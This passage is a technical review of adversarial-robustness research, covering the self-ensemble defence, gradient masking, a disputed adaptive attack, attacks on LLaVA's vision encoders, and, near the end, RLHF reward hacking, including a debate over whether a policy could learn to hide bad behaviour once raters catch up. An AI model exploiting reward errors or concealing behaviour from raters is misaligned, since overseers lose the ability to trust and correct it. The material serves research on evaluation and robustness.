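The results for the last three epochs are also odd. Three successive states of the same network should make similar mistakes, and an attack on one should usually work on the others. Yet combining them raised the reported CIFAR-10 figure from 41.4% to 68.0%, a much larger gain than from combining the layers. On CIFAR-100, replacing this ensemble with three full self-ensembles added only half a point. Fort and Lakshminarayanan found the strength of this ensemble somewhat surprising. These results suggest that CrossMax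 itself contributed more to the scores than the differences between layers did, and the algebra above suggests that much of that contribution could be masking.

They also trained a ResNet18 from scratch on CIFAR-10 to check that the results didn't depend on ImageNet pretraining. Its self-ensemble had 76.9% clean accuracy and 64.1% reported robust accuracy on 1,024 images, with a lower attack figure of 44.5%. This network also needed mixup, which blends each training image with a second one that contributes up to half of the result. Mixup didn't improve robustness without the multi-resolution input, so the stack had some effect on this measure.

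### Light adversarial training

The researchers next repeated the fine-tuning on attacked images. They altered each batch with the one-step attack at 8/255 and trained for only a few epochs.

| Model | CIFAR-10 reported, before and after | CIFAR-100 reported, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Stacked input only | 41.4% → 46.9% | 25.0% → 37.5% |
| Self-ensemble | 53.1% → 67.9% | 46.3% → 47.9% |
| Three self-ensembles | 71.9% → 78.1% | 48.2% → 51.3% |

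For the three self-ensembles, clean accuracy fell by 3.2 points on CIFAR-10 and 6.5 on CIFAR-100. Fort and Lakshminarayanan took the gains in robust accuracy as evidence that their method and adversarial training complement each other. They reported leads over the best existing models of about 5 points on CIFAR-10 and 9 on CIFAR-100. The lower figures for accuracy under attack, 72.7% and 43.0%, would have put the defence about level with those models.

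Adversarial training with one-step attacks is risky because a network can learn to resist only that attack, as one did in the tests by Gomes. Fort and Lakshminarayanan tested their networks with stronger attacks than the one they trained on, so we know the networks hadn't learned to resist only the training attack. But one-step training can still teach a network to produce misleading gradients, which makes the improvement harder to interpret.

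### The argument that gradients were not masked

Fort and Lakshminarayanan argued that gradient masking was unlikely. Their main evidence was a second ablation, on a CIFAR-100 self-ensemble with light adversarial training. They reasoned that if choosing the second-highest score in each class had hidden the gradient, replacing that choice with a simple average should destroy the apparent robustness.

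| Steps before combining | Second-highest score | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Neither subtraction | 46.9% | 40.6% |
| Predictor maximum only | 46.9% | 48.4% |
| Class maximum only | 1.6% | 0% |
| Predictor maximum, then class maximum | 57.8% | 39.1% |
| Class maximum, then predictor maximum | 0% | 0% |

The self-ensemble kept 40.6% with a plain average and no subtractions. Because a plain average has a usable gradient, this is decent evidence that CrossMax did not produce all of the measured robustness. However, the full rule scored 17 points higher, and masking could still explain that gain. Every version also included the random noise, shifts and colour changes, so the comparison doesn't show whether they misled the attack. The full rule's 57.8% is about 10 points above the 47.9% that the same kind of model scored in the main test, so the ablation may have used a weaker attack.

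The researchers sensibly used the version of AutoAttack for randomized defences, and they ran it only at the end, without adjusting the models in response. But this version contains only two attacks, both based on gradients, and leaves out the random search that can sometimes expose gradient masking. The researchers did use that search during development, as part of the standard version of AutoAttack, which doesn't average gradients over the random changes. They also argued that successful attacks looked recognisable, and that this pointed to real robustness.

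AutoAttack can greatly overestimate the robustness of this type of system. In *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks*, Boytsov (2025) built a different randomized ensemble to expose AutoAttack's weaknesses. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, it scored 90.8% under the full AutoAttack suite and 18.2% under an adaptive attack. *Gradient Masking All-at-Once* traces the multi-resolution defence's inflated scores to both CrossMax and randomness, including the random changes that the second ablation left in place.

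## The adaptive attacks on the self-ensemble and the dispute over them

In November 2024, three months after Fort and Lakshminarayanan published the self-ensemble, Jie Zhang, Kristina Nikolić, Nicholas Carlini and Florian Tramèr released an attack designed for it. The first version of *Gradient Masking All-at-Once* wrongly reported that robust accuracy fell to nearly zero at the standard budget of 8/255, because a bug had let the attack change images by much more than that. Fort discovered the bug within three weeks. A corrected attack left the defence with some accuracy, though much less than its designers had measured.

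### The bug

The attack ran PGD in up to 20 rounds, and each round started from the image that the previous one had produced. This is a reasonable way to search, provided that every round measures the perturbation from the original image x₀. The code measured it from the start of the current round instead. Round k should have enforced the first of these limits on its result x_k, but it enforced only the second:

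$$\lVert x_k-x_0\rVert_\infty\le\tfrac{8}{255},\qquad \lVert x_k-x_{k-1}\rVert_\infty\le\tfrac{8}{255}$$

Each round could therefore add up to 8 brightness steps, for a total of up to 8k after k rounds. When Fort reproduced the attack, the largest change was about 15.8 steps after two rounds, 23.6 after three and 30.5 after four, close to the maximum each time.

Fort put the excess at up to 20 times the limit, the most that the default 20 rounds allowed. One attacked image he published had changed by about 83 steps, roughly ten times the limit. In their corrected report, Zhang and his co-authors give a factor of ten and the same bound of 8k steps after k rounds, so the two sides don't really disagree about the size of the error.

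Results at that scale are almost useless for measuring robustness. Changing each pixel value by at most 128 steps can turn any image into the same uniform grey, so by round 16 the attack could erase the image completely. Against such an attack, no classifier can be more accurate than one that gives every image the same label, which scores 10% on CIFAR-10 and 1% on CIFAR-100.

Fort found the error by writing his own version of the attack, which tracked the size of the perturbation throughout. Its results didn't match the published ones, so he examined the original code. Zhang confirmed the problem by email on 10 December 2024, and Tramèr apologized publicly two days later. Both sides quickly agreed on the facts. Comparing each finished image with its original would have exposed the bug immediately. It's a bit surprising that such experienced attackers missed it, since Carlini had co-written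 the 2018 paper on obfuscated gradients.

In his January 2025 note, Fort also described his own adaptive attacks, which stayed within 8/255. He ran them on a version of the defence that combined predictions from 54 layers of a ResNet152. He considered this version much stronger than the public demonstration code that Zhang's group had attacked, and it kept more than 20% accuracy on CIFAR-100.

Fort called the figure preliminary, and his note doesn't give the number of images or the settings of the attack. He concluded that the defence has non-trivial robustness. This seems fair, because an undefended network would score about zero. But 20% is less than half of the 46.3% originally reported for the self-ensemble on CIFAR-100, and well below the 30.1% that the more damaging of the two original attacks had left. Unless the true figure was far above 20%, the designer's own measurement implied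 that the original evaluation had overstated the robustness by a lot. (Fort also argued that some of the successful attacks had changed what people saw in the image.)

### Two checks for misleading gradients

Christian Schlarmann, Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein, who had commented on the defence on the peer-review site OpenReview, joined the corrected version of *Gradient Masking All-at-Once* as co-authors. Croce and Hein had built AutoAttack, the test suite used for the original results. The enlarged group properly limited perturbations to 8/255 and cut robust accuracy to about 11% on CIFAR-10 and 14% on CIFAR-100.

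They used two diagnostics to show that the defence masked its gradients. One was a plot of the loss surface, made by picking two directions in which to change an image and computing the loss at each point on a grid of small steps. If the surface slopes smoothly, the gradient at the starting image is a good guide to where the loss is higher. If it is jagged or flat, the gradient describes only the immediate surroundings, and PGD doesn't reliably find a higher loss.

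The self-ensemble's random changes make its loss vary from one run to the next, and CrossMax adds flat areas to the loss surface. A plot of this surface can show that an attack will be difficult, but not whether adversarial examples exist near the input.

The other diagnostic was a unit test of the attack. In the usual form of this test, the researcher modifies the classifier so that an adversarial example is guaranteed to exist within the budget, then checks whether the attack finds one. A sound attack should nearly always succeed, but this one passed only 60% of the time.

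If an attack misses 40% of the adversarial examples that exist, and real images are about as hard for it as the planted ones, a network with no robustness would appear to have about 40% robust accuracy. The more damaging of the original attacks had left the single self-ensemble with about that much accuracy or less, so those scores were no longer good evidence of robustness. But the planted examples may have been harder or easier to find than real ones, so the 60% success rate on them can't be used to correct the scores directly.

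### Four changes to the attack

The corrected attack differed from a standard one in four ways, and each addresses a particular obstacle.

The attack took more steps. When gradients are noisy, errors in successive steps partly cancel, and a long run can cross flat areas where a short one would stop. This is the easiest change to make, and any evaluation should include it, because if accuracy keeps falling as the number of steps grows, the attack hasn't finished.

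The researchers also attacked a substitute network that averages the layers' scores instead of combining them with CrossMax, then gave the resulting images to the real defence. CrossMax takes each class's score mostly from one or two layers at a time, so its gradient leaves out the others, and when an attack weakens one layer, another can take its place. The average's gradient passes through every layer at every step. Images that fool the average may still fail against CrossMax, because an attack can change the average by pushing a single layer to an extreme score, which CrossMax was designed to disregard. Continuing the attack after the average's answer has changed tends to change the answers of more layers.

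A third change averaged gradients over many draws of the random noise and shifts. PGD uses only the sign of each pixel's gradient, and averaging makes that sign correct more often. Suppose the randomness makes a pixel's gradient vary with a standard deviation five times its true average. A single draw then gives the right sign 58% of the time, compared with 81% for an average over 20 draws, the number in AutoAttack's version for randomized defences, and 98% for an average over 100. The original evaluation also averaged over randomness, but 20 draws may have been too few, and averaging does not remove the flat areas that CrossMax creates.

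Finally, the researchers changed the loss that the attack maximises. Two losses can classify the same images as errors but give the attack very different directions before an image is misclassified, which is why changing the loss alone had been enough to break the defence by Pang and colleagues.

None of these techniques was new in 2024. *Where Does the Robustness Come from?* (2020) applied adaptive attacks to ensembles whose members receive transformed copies of an image, and concluded that such ensembles are less robust than expected. The self-ensemble also uses the layers inside one network, but its weakness seems to be much the same.

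### What remained after the correction

The table puts the figures for the defence next to those for adversarially trained networks, all at 8/255.

| Model and test | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Same label for every image | 10% | 1% |
| Self-ensemble, as first reported | 53.1% | 46.3% |
| Self-ensemble, lower of the original attack figures | 43.8% | 30.1% |
| 54-layer self-ensemble, Fort's adaptive attack | not measured | over 20% |
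| Public version, corrected adaptive attack | about 11% | about 14% |
| Average of the robust models on RobustBench | 53.4% | 32.1% |
| Best adversarially trained model | 75.3% | at least 42.7% |

The averages come from Bunzel, who counted 98 robust models for CIFAR-10 and 38 for CIFAR-100. MeanSparse, a method by Amini and colleagues, set the CIFAR-10 record when applied to a very large network. The leaderboard's CIFAR-10 entries end in 2024, but no higher figure seems to have appeared since. For CIFAR-100, the best figure was 42.7% when the self-ensemble came out, so the current record is at least that high.

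On CIFAR-10, the defence scored the same under adaptive attack as a classifier that ignores the image. That comparison is slightly harsh, because such a classifier is also useless on clean images, and an ordinary accurate network scores zero under attack. The CIFAR-100 result is more encouraging, at about 14 times the score of a constant answer. The adaptive attacks therefore support the middle explanation, partial robustness, over a complete break. Most of the measured robustness was masking, and the remainder is small compared with that from adversarial training.

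The 11% and 14% figures are also uncertain, since a better attack could lower them further and Zhang and his co-authors used only 100 test images. An observed 14% on that sample is compatible with about 9% to 22% on the full test set, so Fort's figure of over 20%, for a stronger version, may not conflict with theirs.

The attackers used the public code, so they didn't test the largest models in the original paper, which combined three separately trained self-ensembles. They also couldn't test the version with light adversarial training, because its designers hadn't released one. No published adaptive attack has therefore tested the models behind the claims of record robustness, and there doesn't seem to have been any later independent evaluation of the defence. It would be surprising if the three-part ensemble held up, since it uses the same CrossMax rule and the same random changes as the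 version that failed. The adversarially trained version would probably keep more accuracy under attack, but mainly because adversarial training works without the rest of the defence.

An experiment by Boytsov gives another reason for doubt. Boytsov put a small denoising network in front of a fixed classifier and trained only the denoiser on attacked images, for at most one pass through the data and with a learning rate of around 0.000001. Nothing in the combined network blocks gradients, and it has a shortcut connection, which normally helps them flow. Yet 50 steps of PGD with five restarts lowered accuracy by only a few percentage points, while an attack with a substitute gradient succeeded almost every time. Gradient-free attacks partly worked, but they failed when each query went to one of three such networks chosen at random.

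The self-ensemble also relied on randomness and on brief training with small steps. A similar recipe produced masking in Boytsov's networks even without CrossMax, though the causes may differ. Boytsov notes that RobustBench doesn't accept randomized models, so the self-ensemble's comparison with the leaderboard was unofficial.

### Adding a robust encoder to a fragile one

The self-ensemble combined many layers that were each easy to fool. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (Malik, Naseer and Khan, 2026) tested whether adding a single robust member to an ensemble would do better. The experiments used LLaVA, a language model that receives images through a vision encoder (a network that turns a picture into numbers the language model can use). Malik, Naseer and Khan gave LLaVA one encoder or two and attacked the complete system.

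CLIP is an ordinary encoder, and FARE is CLIP with some adversarial training. AdvXL-G and AdvXL-H had adversarial training on a very large scale. The scores below measure how closely the model's captions for photographs from the COCO dataset match captions that people wrote.

| Vision encoders | No attack | Attack at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 126.5 | 8.4 |
| FARE | 117.9 | 46.7 |
| AdvXL-G | 110.4 | 75.6 |
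| AdvXL-H | 108.4 | 72.7 |
| AdvXL-G and CLIP | 125.9 | 10.9 |
| AdvXL-G and FARE | 116.8 | 49.3 |
| AdvXL-G and AdvXL-H | 108.9 | 77.1 |

Under attack, each mixed pair scored only slightly above its weaker member. The pattern held under a stronger attack, where AdvXL-G and FARE together scored 19.7, compared with 18.0 for FARE alone and 47.1 for AdvXL-G alone. On VQAv2, a set of questions about photographs, CLIP and AdvXL-G together answered 30.2% correctly under attack, which was worse than either CLIP alone (33.8%) or AdvXL-G alone (41.3%). Malik and colleagues conclude that the least robust component inherently limits an ensemble's robustness.

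"Inherently" seems too strong. On clean images, the model with AdvXL-G and CLIP wrote captions almost exactly as good as with CLIP alone, which suggests that training had taught it to rely on CLIP, the more informative encoder on those images. Nothing required the two encoders to agree, so an attacker only had to mislead CLIP. A system that refused to answer when the encoders disagreed might have done much better, though it would have refused more often, but these experiments don't include one. The result is still a warning for any design that feeds several representations into one network and lets the network weigh them, as the self-ensemble does with its stacked resolutions.

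The same researchers measured how attacks transfer between encoders. The model with AdvXL-G scored 109.8, about its clean score, on images attacked at 8/255 to fool the model with CLIP. The model with CLIP still scored 113.8 on images attacked to fool the model with AdvXL-G. The pair scored 10.9 under attack, far lower than these transfer results alone would suggest.

Malik and colleagues also found that adding random noise to images before captioning raised the CLIP model from near zero to about the level of the robust models. The improvement survived an attack that averaged over the noise. They still recommend it only against attackers who don't know the details of the defence, and say the gain doesn't extend to fully adaptive white-box attacks, a caution that would also have been appropriate for the self-ensemble.

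### When one perturbation can fool every level

Fort and Lakshminarayanan based the layer ensemble on the finding that attacks on one layer mostly leave distant layers' predictions unchanged. The corrected attack still produced perturbations that defeat the ensemble. A simple model, which isn't from any of these papers, helps explain why.

Suppose there are L predictors, each approximately linear near a given image. The gradient g_i of predictor i gives the effect of each pixel on the wrong class's lead. A perturbation δ changes the predictor's answer once g_i · δ reaches a margin m, which is the same for all predictors. The entries of every gradient behave like draws from a normal distribution with the same variance, and corresponding entries of any two gradients have correlation ρ.

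The best attack on predictor i alone is ε sign(g_i). It moves any other predictor by only ρ times as much. If ρ is zero, there is no transfer at all. To attack all L together, the attacker uses the sign of the summed gradients:

$$\delta=\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(g_1+g_2+\dots+g_L)$$

With many pixels, this moves every predictor by the same fraction of what a dedicated attack would achieve, and fooling all of them takes a budget larger by the factor

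$$\sqrt{\frac{L}{1+(L-1)\rho}}$$

No other perturbation does better in this model, because δ already moves the average predictor as far as the budget allows.

| Correlation between gradients | 4 predictors | 16 predictors | 54 predictors | No limit on number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 4.0 | 7.3 | unlimited |
| 0.1 | 1.8 | 2.5 | 2.9 | 3.2 |
| 0.3 | 1.5 | 1.7 | 1.8 | 1.8 |

A joint attack can therefore exist even when attacks on one predictor don't transfer to the others. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a single perturbation can move a little in the direction that fools each predictor, and its required size grows only with the square root of the number of predictors. If 1/255 is enough to fool each predictor separately, 8/255 is enough to fool 64 uncorrelated ones together. Once attacks transfer even slightly, adding predictors soon stops helping. With a correlation of 0.1,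 no number of predictors can increase the required size by more than a factor of 3.2.

A joint attack fails in two situations. In the first, the gradients oppose one another, so raising the wrong class's score in one predictor lowers it in another. Low transfer indicates roughly unrelated gradients, not the conflicting ones a defender needs. Yun and colleagues' detector may be an example of conflict, since the gradients for fooling its classifier and for lowering its recovery score mostly pointed in opposite directions. Different resolutions of one image are less likely to produce conflicting gradients, because a coarse pattern appears in every copy.

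In the second situation, each predictor is already fairly robust. If fooling one takes a perturbation of 5/255, then fooling three uncorrelated ones takes about 8.7/255, just outside the standard budget. Checking several levels would then help, but only if the system requires them to agree, and the predictors' own robustness would still have to come from elsewhere. The pair of robust encoders in LLaVA doesn't test this, since the language model could rely on either one.

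The model simplifies a lot, since real networks are only roughly linear within 8/255 of an image, margins differ between predictors, and an attacker has to find the joint direction despite any masking the defence produces. Still, the joint attack in *NEO-KD* did the most damage even though transfer between exits was low, which is some evidence that the model's basic idea holds in practice.

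## Attacks that people can recognise and whether they show robustness

Besides test scores, Fort and Lakshminarayanan cited the appearance of attacks as evidence that their defence was robust. Attacks on an ordinary classifier usually look like faint noise, but attacks on their stacked-input network often looked like the class the attacker wanted. When they allowed changes of up to 128 brightness steps, the attack added an edge that split a pear into two apples, and turned a white cloud into the snow on a mountain. They proposed the Interpretability-Robustness Hypothesis, that a model whose attacks typically look meaningful to people will also be robust.

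A recognisable attack does not by itself show that a network is robust. If drawing an apple were the only way to make a network classify an image as an apple, an attacker couldn't fool it without changing what a person sees. But robustness concerns every perturbation within the budget, and a recognisable attack is just one perturbation that one search found. A smaller, meaningless one may exist nearby.

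### Evidence for a link

*Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (2023) credits Tsipras and colleagues with first noticing that adversarially trained networks have gradients that make sense to people. Researchers call these perceptually aligned gradients. Following one towards a class adds features that people associate with that class.

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, found a related difference inside the networks. They altered one photograph until a network's last internal layer responded to it almost as it did to a second photograph. With an ordinary network, the result still looked like the first photograph. With an adversarially trained network, it resembled the second, and the search found no close match near the first. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General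 Property of Robust Classifiers?*, also found aligned gradients under randomized smoothing, so adversarial training isn't the only way to produce them.

These results all run from robustness to recognisable attacks, and the hypothesis runs the other way. Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, tested that direction by training networks to have aligned gradients without showing them any attacked images. Their loss was

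$$L_{\text{CE}}(f(x),y)+\lambda\sum_{t}\Bigl(1-\cos\bigl(\nabla_x f_t(x),\,g_t(x)\bigr)\Bigr)$$

The first term is the usual classification loss. The second penalizes the network when the gradient of its score for class t points away from g_t(x), a direction that should make the image look more like class t. The simplest choice for g_t(x) was the difference between the image and some picture of class t. A better choice came from comparing how a diffusion model would denoise the image with and without the class label. The table gives results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with AutoAttack at 8/255.

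| Training | No attack | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.6% | 0.0% |
| Gradients towards one picture of each class | 79.5% | 13.5% |
| Gradients from a diffusion model | 78.6% | 24.0% |
| Adversarial training | 82.5% | 37.6% |

Raising λ made the gradients more recognisable and the networks more robust. This is probably the best evidence for the hypothesis, though the effect depended on the network. In a vision transformer, the diffusion gradients gave 22.1% robust accuracy and the simpler gradients about 0.2%. An adaptive test would be useful because the method trains the same gradients that most of AutoAttack follows. AutoAttack also includes a gradient-free search, which makes gradient masking slightly less of a concern.

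### Natural-looking attacks on an ordinary model

The look of an attack also depends on how the attacker searches. Fort and Whitaker (2025), in *Direct Ascent Synthesis*, showed this with CLIP, which turns pictures and captions into lists of numbers and gives a matching pair a high score. If an attacker starts from a blank image and adjusts its pixels to raise the score for some caption, the result is normally noise that CLIP rates as an excellent match. Fort and Whitaker instead wrote the picture as a sum of components of every size from 1 by 1 to 224 by 224 pixels:

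$$I=\tfrac12+\tfrac12\tanh\Bigl(\sum_{r=1}^{224}\mathrm{resize}_{224}(P_r)\Bigr)$$

Each P_r is a colour picture r pixels wide, and the method enlarges it to full size before adding it to the others. The tanh function keeps brightness between 0 and 1. At each of 100 steps, the method makes 32 copies of the combined picture with random noise and random shifts of up to 56 pixels. It then works out how the scores from three CLIP models depend on each component and adjusts all the components together.

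The results are recognisable pictures of volcanic eruptions, Cambridge in winter and other subjects, though nobody trained these models to produce images. An earlier version of the method, in the 2024 paper, turned a portrait of Isaac Newton into Albert Einstein by changing mainly the face. That paper also added the method's components one at a time. A full-resolution perturbation alone gave noise, adding random noise during the search gave a hint of structure, and adding random shifts gave recognisable buildings. The picture became coherent only when all the resolutions were included.

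The pictures also have a natural frequency spectrum. In photographs, power falls roughly as 1/f², where f is the number of times a pattern repeats across the image, and the synthesized pictures follow the same rule. A rough calculation, which isn't from either paper, suggests that this comes mostly from the way the method writes the picture. Let G be the gradient of the score with respect to the full-size image. Each value in component r controls a patch of about (224/r)² pixels, so its gradient is the sum of G over that patch. One step therefore changes the image by an amount proportional to

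$$\sum_{r=1}^{224}\left(\frac{224}{r}\right)^2 A_r\,G$$

where A_r averages over the patches. A pattern that repeats f times survives this averaging only if r is at least about 2f, so the step multiplies its strength by roughly

$$\sum_{r=2f}^{224}\left(\frac{224}{r}\right)^2\approx\frac{224^2}{2f}$$

for all but the finest patterns. Doubling f halves the amplitude and quarters the power, which is the 1/f² rule. The first step would produce this spectrum even if G were pure noise, so the spectrum is weak evidence about CLIP. The buildings are another matter. Noise with a 1/f² spectrum looks like clouds, so the shapes must come from something CLIP has learned.

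However, CLIP is not robust. Malik and colleagues found that captions from a model using it became nearly worthless under attack at 8/255. Attacks on the same network can therefore look like noise or like a picture of Cambridge, depending on how the attacker represents the perturbation, and an attacker who only wants to fool the network will choose the noise. A recognisable attack is evidence of robustness only if the search had a good chance of finding an unrecognisable one.

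This may also explain part of what Fort and Lakshminarayanan saw. They attacked the stacked-input network with ordinary gradient steps, but the network itself made coarse copies of the image with random shifts and noise, and the gradient passed through those copies. The same copies, shifts and noise made attacks on CLIP look natural.

In a forum comment on the 2024 work, a reader pointed out that the method has a close forerunner in VQGAN+CLIP, a popular way of making images in 2021. Both methods raise a CLIP score averaged over random alterations, but VQGAN+CLIP does so by adjusting the inputs of a network already trained to produce images. One common alteration blacked out everything except a random rectangle. The commenter suggested that this, like using several resolutions, pushes the search towards large-scale structure and away from uniform texture.

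### Recognisable attacks on weak defences

Yang, Zhang and colleagues had already shown in *ME-Net* (2019) that recognisable gradients and high robustness do not always occur together. They argued that people classify images by their global structure, while adversarial perturbations are local. Their defence discards pixels at random and rebuilds the image on the assumption that its overall structure is simple. It kept more than 91% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against attacks prepared on a copy of the network.

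*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) tests ME-Net against attackers who know about the defence. An attack that ignored the randomness left 35% accuracy at 8/255, and averaging the gradient over 40 random masks lowered this to 15%. The accuracy of a version with adversarial training fell from 50% to 32%, whereas adversarial training alone achieves at least 40%. When the attackers removed the masking and rebuilding steps and examined only the classifier, they found highly interpretable gradients. They also couldn't get its accuracy below 10%, which surprised them because it had been trained in the standard way on rebuilt images.

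The self-ensemble followed the same pattern. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, the corrected version of *Gradient Masking All-at-Once*, describe its gradients as highly aligned with human perception, although their attack left it with little accuracy. Some of their successful perturbations were recognisable, such as one that turned a cat into a dog, and others weren't. They conclude that interpretability is not a trustworthy signal of robustness. (They cite Ganz and colleagues in support, which is odd, since that paper reached nearly the opposite conclusion.)

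A comparison in the original paper also suggests that recognisable attacks are not a reliable sign of robustness. Attacks that started from a plain grey image produced clear pictures on the stacked-input network, but only suggestive patterns on the best adversarially trained CIFAR-100 network, even though the latter was at least three times as robust.

The weaker hypothesis that aligned gradients come with a little robustness may well be true, because ME-Net's classifier and the self-ensemble both kept some accuracy where an undefended network would have none. But aligned gradients don't indicate how robust a network is.

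Robust networks do not always give recognisable attacks either. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) started from random noise and changed it until a network was more than 90% confident in a chosen class. None of the resulting images were recognisable when the network had 43% robust accuracy. When it had 71%, they could recognise a horse, a dog and a deer, but not most other classes.

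They attribute this to the number of directions in which a class's images vary. They measure this number as (Σλ_j)²/Σλ_j², where λ_j is the variance along direction j. The measure equals k when the variance is spread evenly over k directions. Real photographs of a CIFAR-10 class score about 10. Images that an ordinary network confidently puts in the class score about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, and even for the most robust networks the score is around 250. A region that extends in nearly every direction comes close to any image, which would make adversarial examples hard to avoid.

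Across 18 networks, higher robust accuracy was correlated with fewer dimensions, but part of that correlation probably comes from the sampling. The search starts from noise, which varies equally in all directions. If a tiny change is enough to produce the desired output from a network, the finished samples are still mostly noise, so the measured dimension is bound to be high.

### When an attack changes what people see

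Fort answered the adaptive attacks partly by questioning what should count as a successful attack. In his January 2025 note, he argued that attacks on a strong self-ensemble often change what people see in the image too, even within a perturbation limit of 8/255. He had shown two examples in a lecture at EPFL in November 2024. One attack changed the model's answer from "house" to "road", and the other from "sea" to "mountain". The audience chose from a short list of classes and mostly gave the same wrong answers as the model.

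This is an interesting demonstration rather than an experiment, and two images can't show how often the effect occurs. Fort gives no vote counts and doesn't mention asking the audience about the originals. CIFAR images are so small that some people might call an unaltered image of a house a road if the list offered few alternatives.

Bartoldson and colleagues had already studied this more systematically. Three people and GPT-4 labelled all 2,629 attacked images that had fooled their adversarially trained network, and the people then labelled the originals. The people were on average 25 percentage points less accurate on the attacked versions. The researchers accepted an attacked image as valid if two of the four labellers, or one confident person, still gave the original label. By this rule, 727 images (28%) were invalid. On 39% of those, most of the people made the same mistake as the network.

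So the effect Fort describes is real, at least for robust networks, but it can't account for the self-ensemble's low accuracy under attack. If 28% of the successful attacks on the self-ensemble were also invalid, leaving those images out would raise its accuracy under the corrected attack only from about 11% to 15% on CIFAR-10, and from 14% to 18% on CIFAR-100.

The Bartoldson study is a good model for a proper test, but its three human labellers all belonged to the research team. A better test would show randomly chosen successful attacks to outsiders who don't know its purpose, and let them choose any class or "none of these". Each person should see only the original or the attacked version of an image. For comparison, the test also needs images with random noise of the same strength and attacks on an ordinary network, because people make mistakes on tiny pictures anyway. To support Fort's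 claim, the attacks on the self-ensemble would have to move people towards the attacker's label more than either comparison does.

### Robust networks and human categories

Even that test would cover only small changes to photographs. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, compared people with robust networks on images that lie much further from any photograph. They took four adversarially trained ImageNet classifiers and searched for images on which two of them confidently disagreed. For classifiers f and h and classes A and B, the search minimized

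$$-\log f(A\mid x)-\log h(B\mid x)$$

The attack adjusted the inputs of an image generator instead of the pixels, so the resulting images contained object-like forms. It used no gradients, so gradient masking couldn't affect it. The researchers made 1,008 images this way and recruited 60 people, who chose between the two classes and rated their confidence. Ten people judged each image.

| Predictor of one person's answer | Agreement |
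|---|---|
| Four robust models, on images made to set them against another model | 48.6–51.3% |
| The same four, on images made with the other models | 64.6–72.0% |
| 17 other robust models | 60.7–73.2% (mean 67.3%) |
| One other person | 81.3% |
| Majority of the other nine people | 85.0–86.8% |

The first row is less striking than it looks, because the average over all four models has to be about 50%. The two models in a pair always choose opposite classes, so each human answer agrees with exactly one of them. One model could still have matched people much better than the others, but none did, even on images on which all ten people agreed.

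The 17 other models are better evidence, because Reznik and colleagues didn't use them to make the images. Their classifications still matched people's judgments 14 percentage points less often than people's judgments matched one another. The comparison is slightly unfair to the models, since the images were chosen to make robust classifiers disagree, with no similar search for images on which people disagree. But the more robust of the 17 were no closer to human judgments than the rest.

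These results don't contradict the networks' robust accuracy, because adversarial training directly constrains a network's answers only close to its training images. The results do affect Fort's proposal to consider human perception when deciding whether an attack has succeeded. People agree with one another well enough to serve as the standard, but high robust accuracy can't replace their judgments. An evaluator would have to collect human labels for the attacked images, and should compare a model's agreement with people to the 81% agreement between two people found here, rather than to 100%.

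## Reward models that must score reworded answers alike

Human judgments are also the raw material for reward models. A rater reads a prompt x and two answers, and picks the better one. Call it y₊ and the other y₋. The reward model r gives every answer a score, and training usually minimizes the Bradley–Terry loss:

$$L=-\mathbb{E}\bigl[\log\sigma\bigl(r(x,y_+)-r(x,y_-)\bigr)\bigr],\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

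The function σ turns the gap between two answers' scores into a predicted chance that a person prefers the first. A gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%.

The developer then trains a language model, called the policy, to write high-scoring answers. This is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, and it usually maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[r(x,y)\bigr]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$$

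where π is the policy and π₀ is the model it started as. The KL term measures how far the policy's answers have drifted from those of the original model, and β sets the penalty for drifting.

This process finds the reward model's errors because favoring high scores favors errors that raise the score as well as real quality. Suppose each score is r = u + e, where u is the answer's real quality and e is the error, and that u and e are independent across answers and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. If someone samples 64 answers and keeps the one with the highest score, that score will on average be about 3.3 above the mean, and half of that difference will be error. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, similarly describes reward hacking as the result of optimizing an estimate in place of the real target. Typical symptoms are repetitive,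 wordy or stylistically exaggerated answers.

### How much the errors matter

Researchers at FAR AI, an AI safety organization, have argued that such errors threaten most plans for aligning advanced AI. These plans typically use a helper, which is one machine-learning system, to train or check another, the main system. If the main system gains by exploiting the helper's errors, training will teach it to do so. The researchers rated the risk as high when the helper's output is the training signal, as with a reward model, and much lower when a system only imitates human examples. They doubted that more capable helpers would solve the problem, because they had trained an opponent that beat KataGo, a superhuman Go program, 97% of the time, using less than 14% of the computing used to train KataGo.

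One critic replied that in RLHF the reward model only has to be accurate about the answers the current policy gives, not every possible answer. When the policy starts to exploit an error, the bad answers appear among those that developers send to human raters. The raters mark them down, the developers retrain the reward model, and the exploit no longer earns a high reward. On this view, poor robustness means that developers need more labels, which is a problem of sample efficiency and seems to ease as models get larger. The critic assumes that the policy can't fool the raters.

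FAR AI's side accepted much of this but thought the number of labels could be enormous. If raters have to correct nearly every exploit separately, the reward model saves no work compared with having people score the policy's answers directly. Explicit adversarial training hasn't made image classifiers secure, so they saw no reason to expect the accidental version in RLHF to do better. They also expected RLHF to need more labels once training has to teach abilities the original model lacks.

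The critic expected a hacked reward model to produce a worse product, which companies would notice early and want to fix. The other side replied that a policy rewarded for bad behaviour, even briefly, might learn to hide it when the raters catch up.

Neither side had figures for how many other errors one human correction fixes, which is the quantity that matters most. Training a reward model to score reworded answers alike can raise that number, because a label on one wording then applies to many.

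### Testing reward models with reworded text

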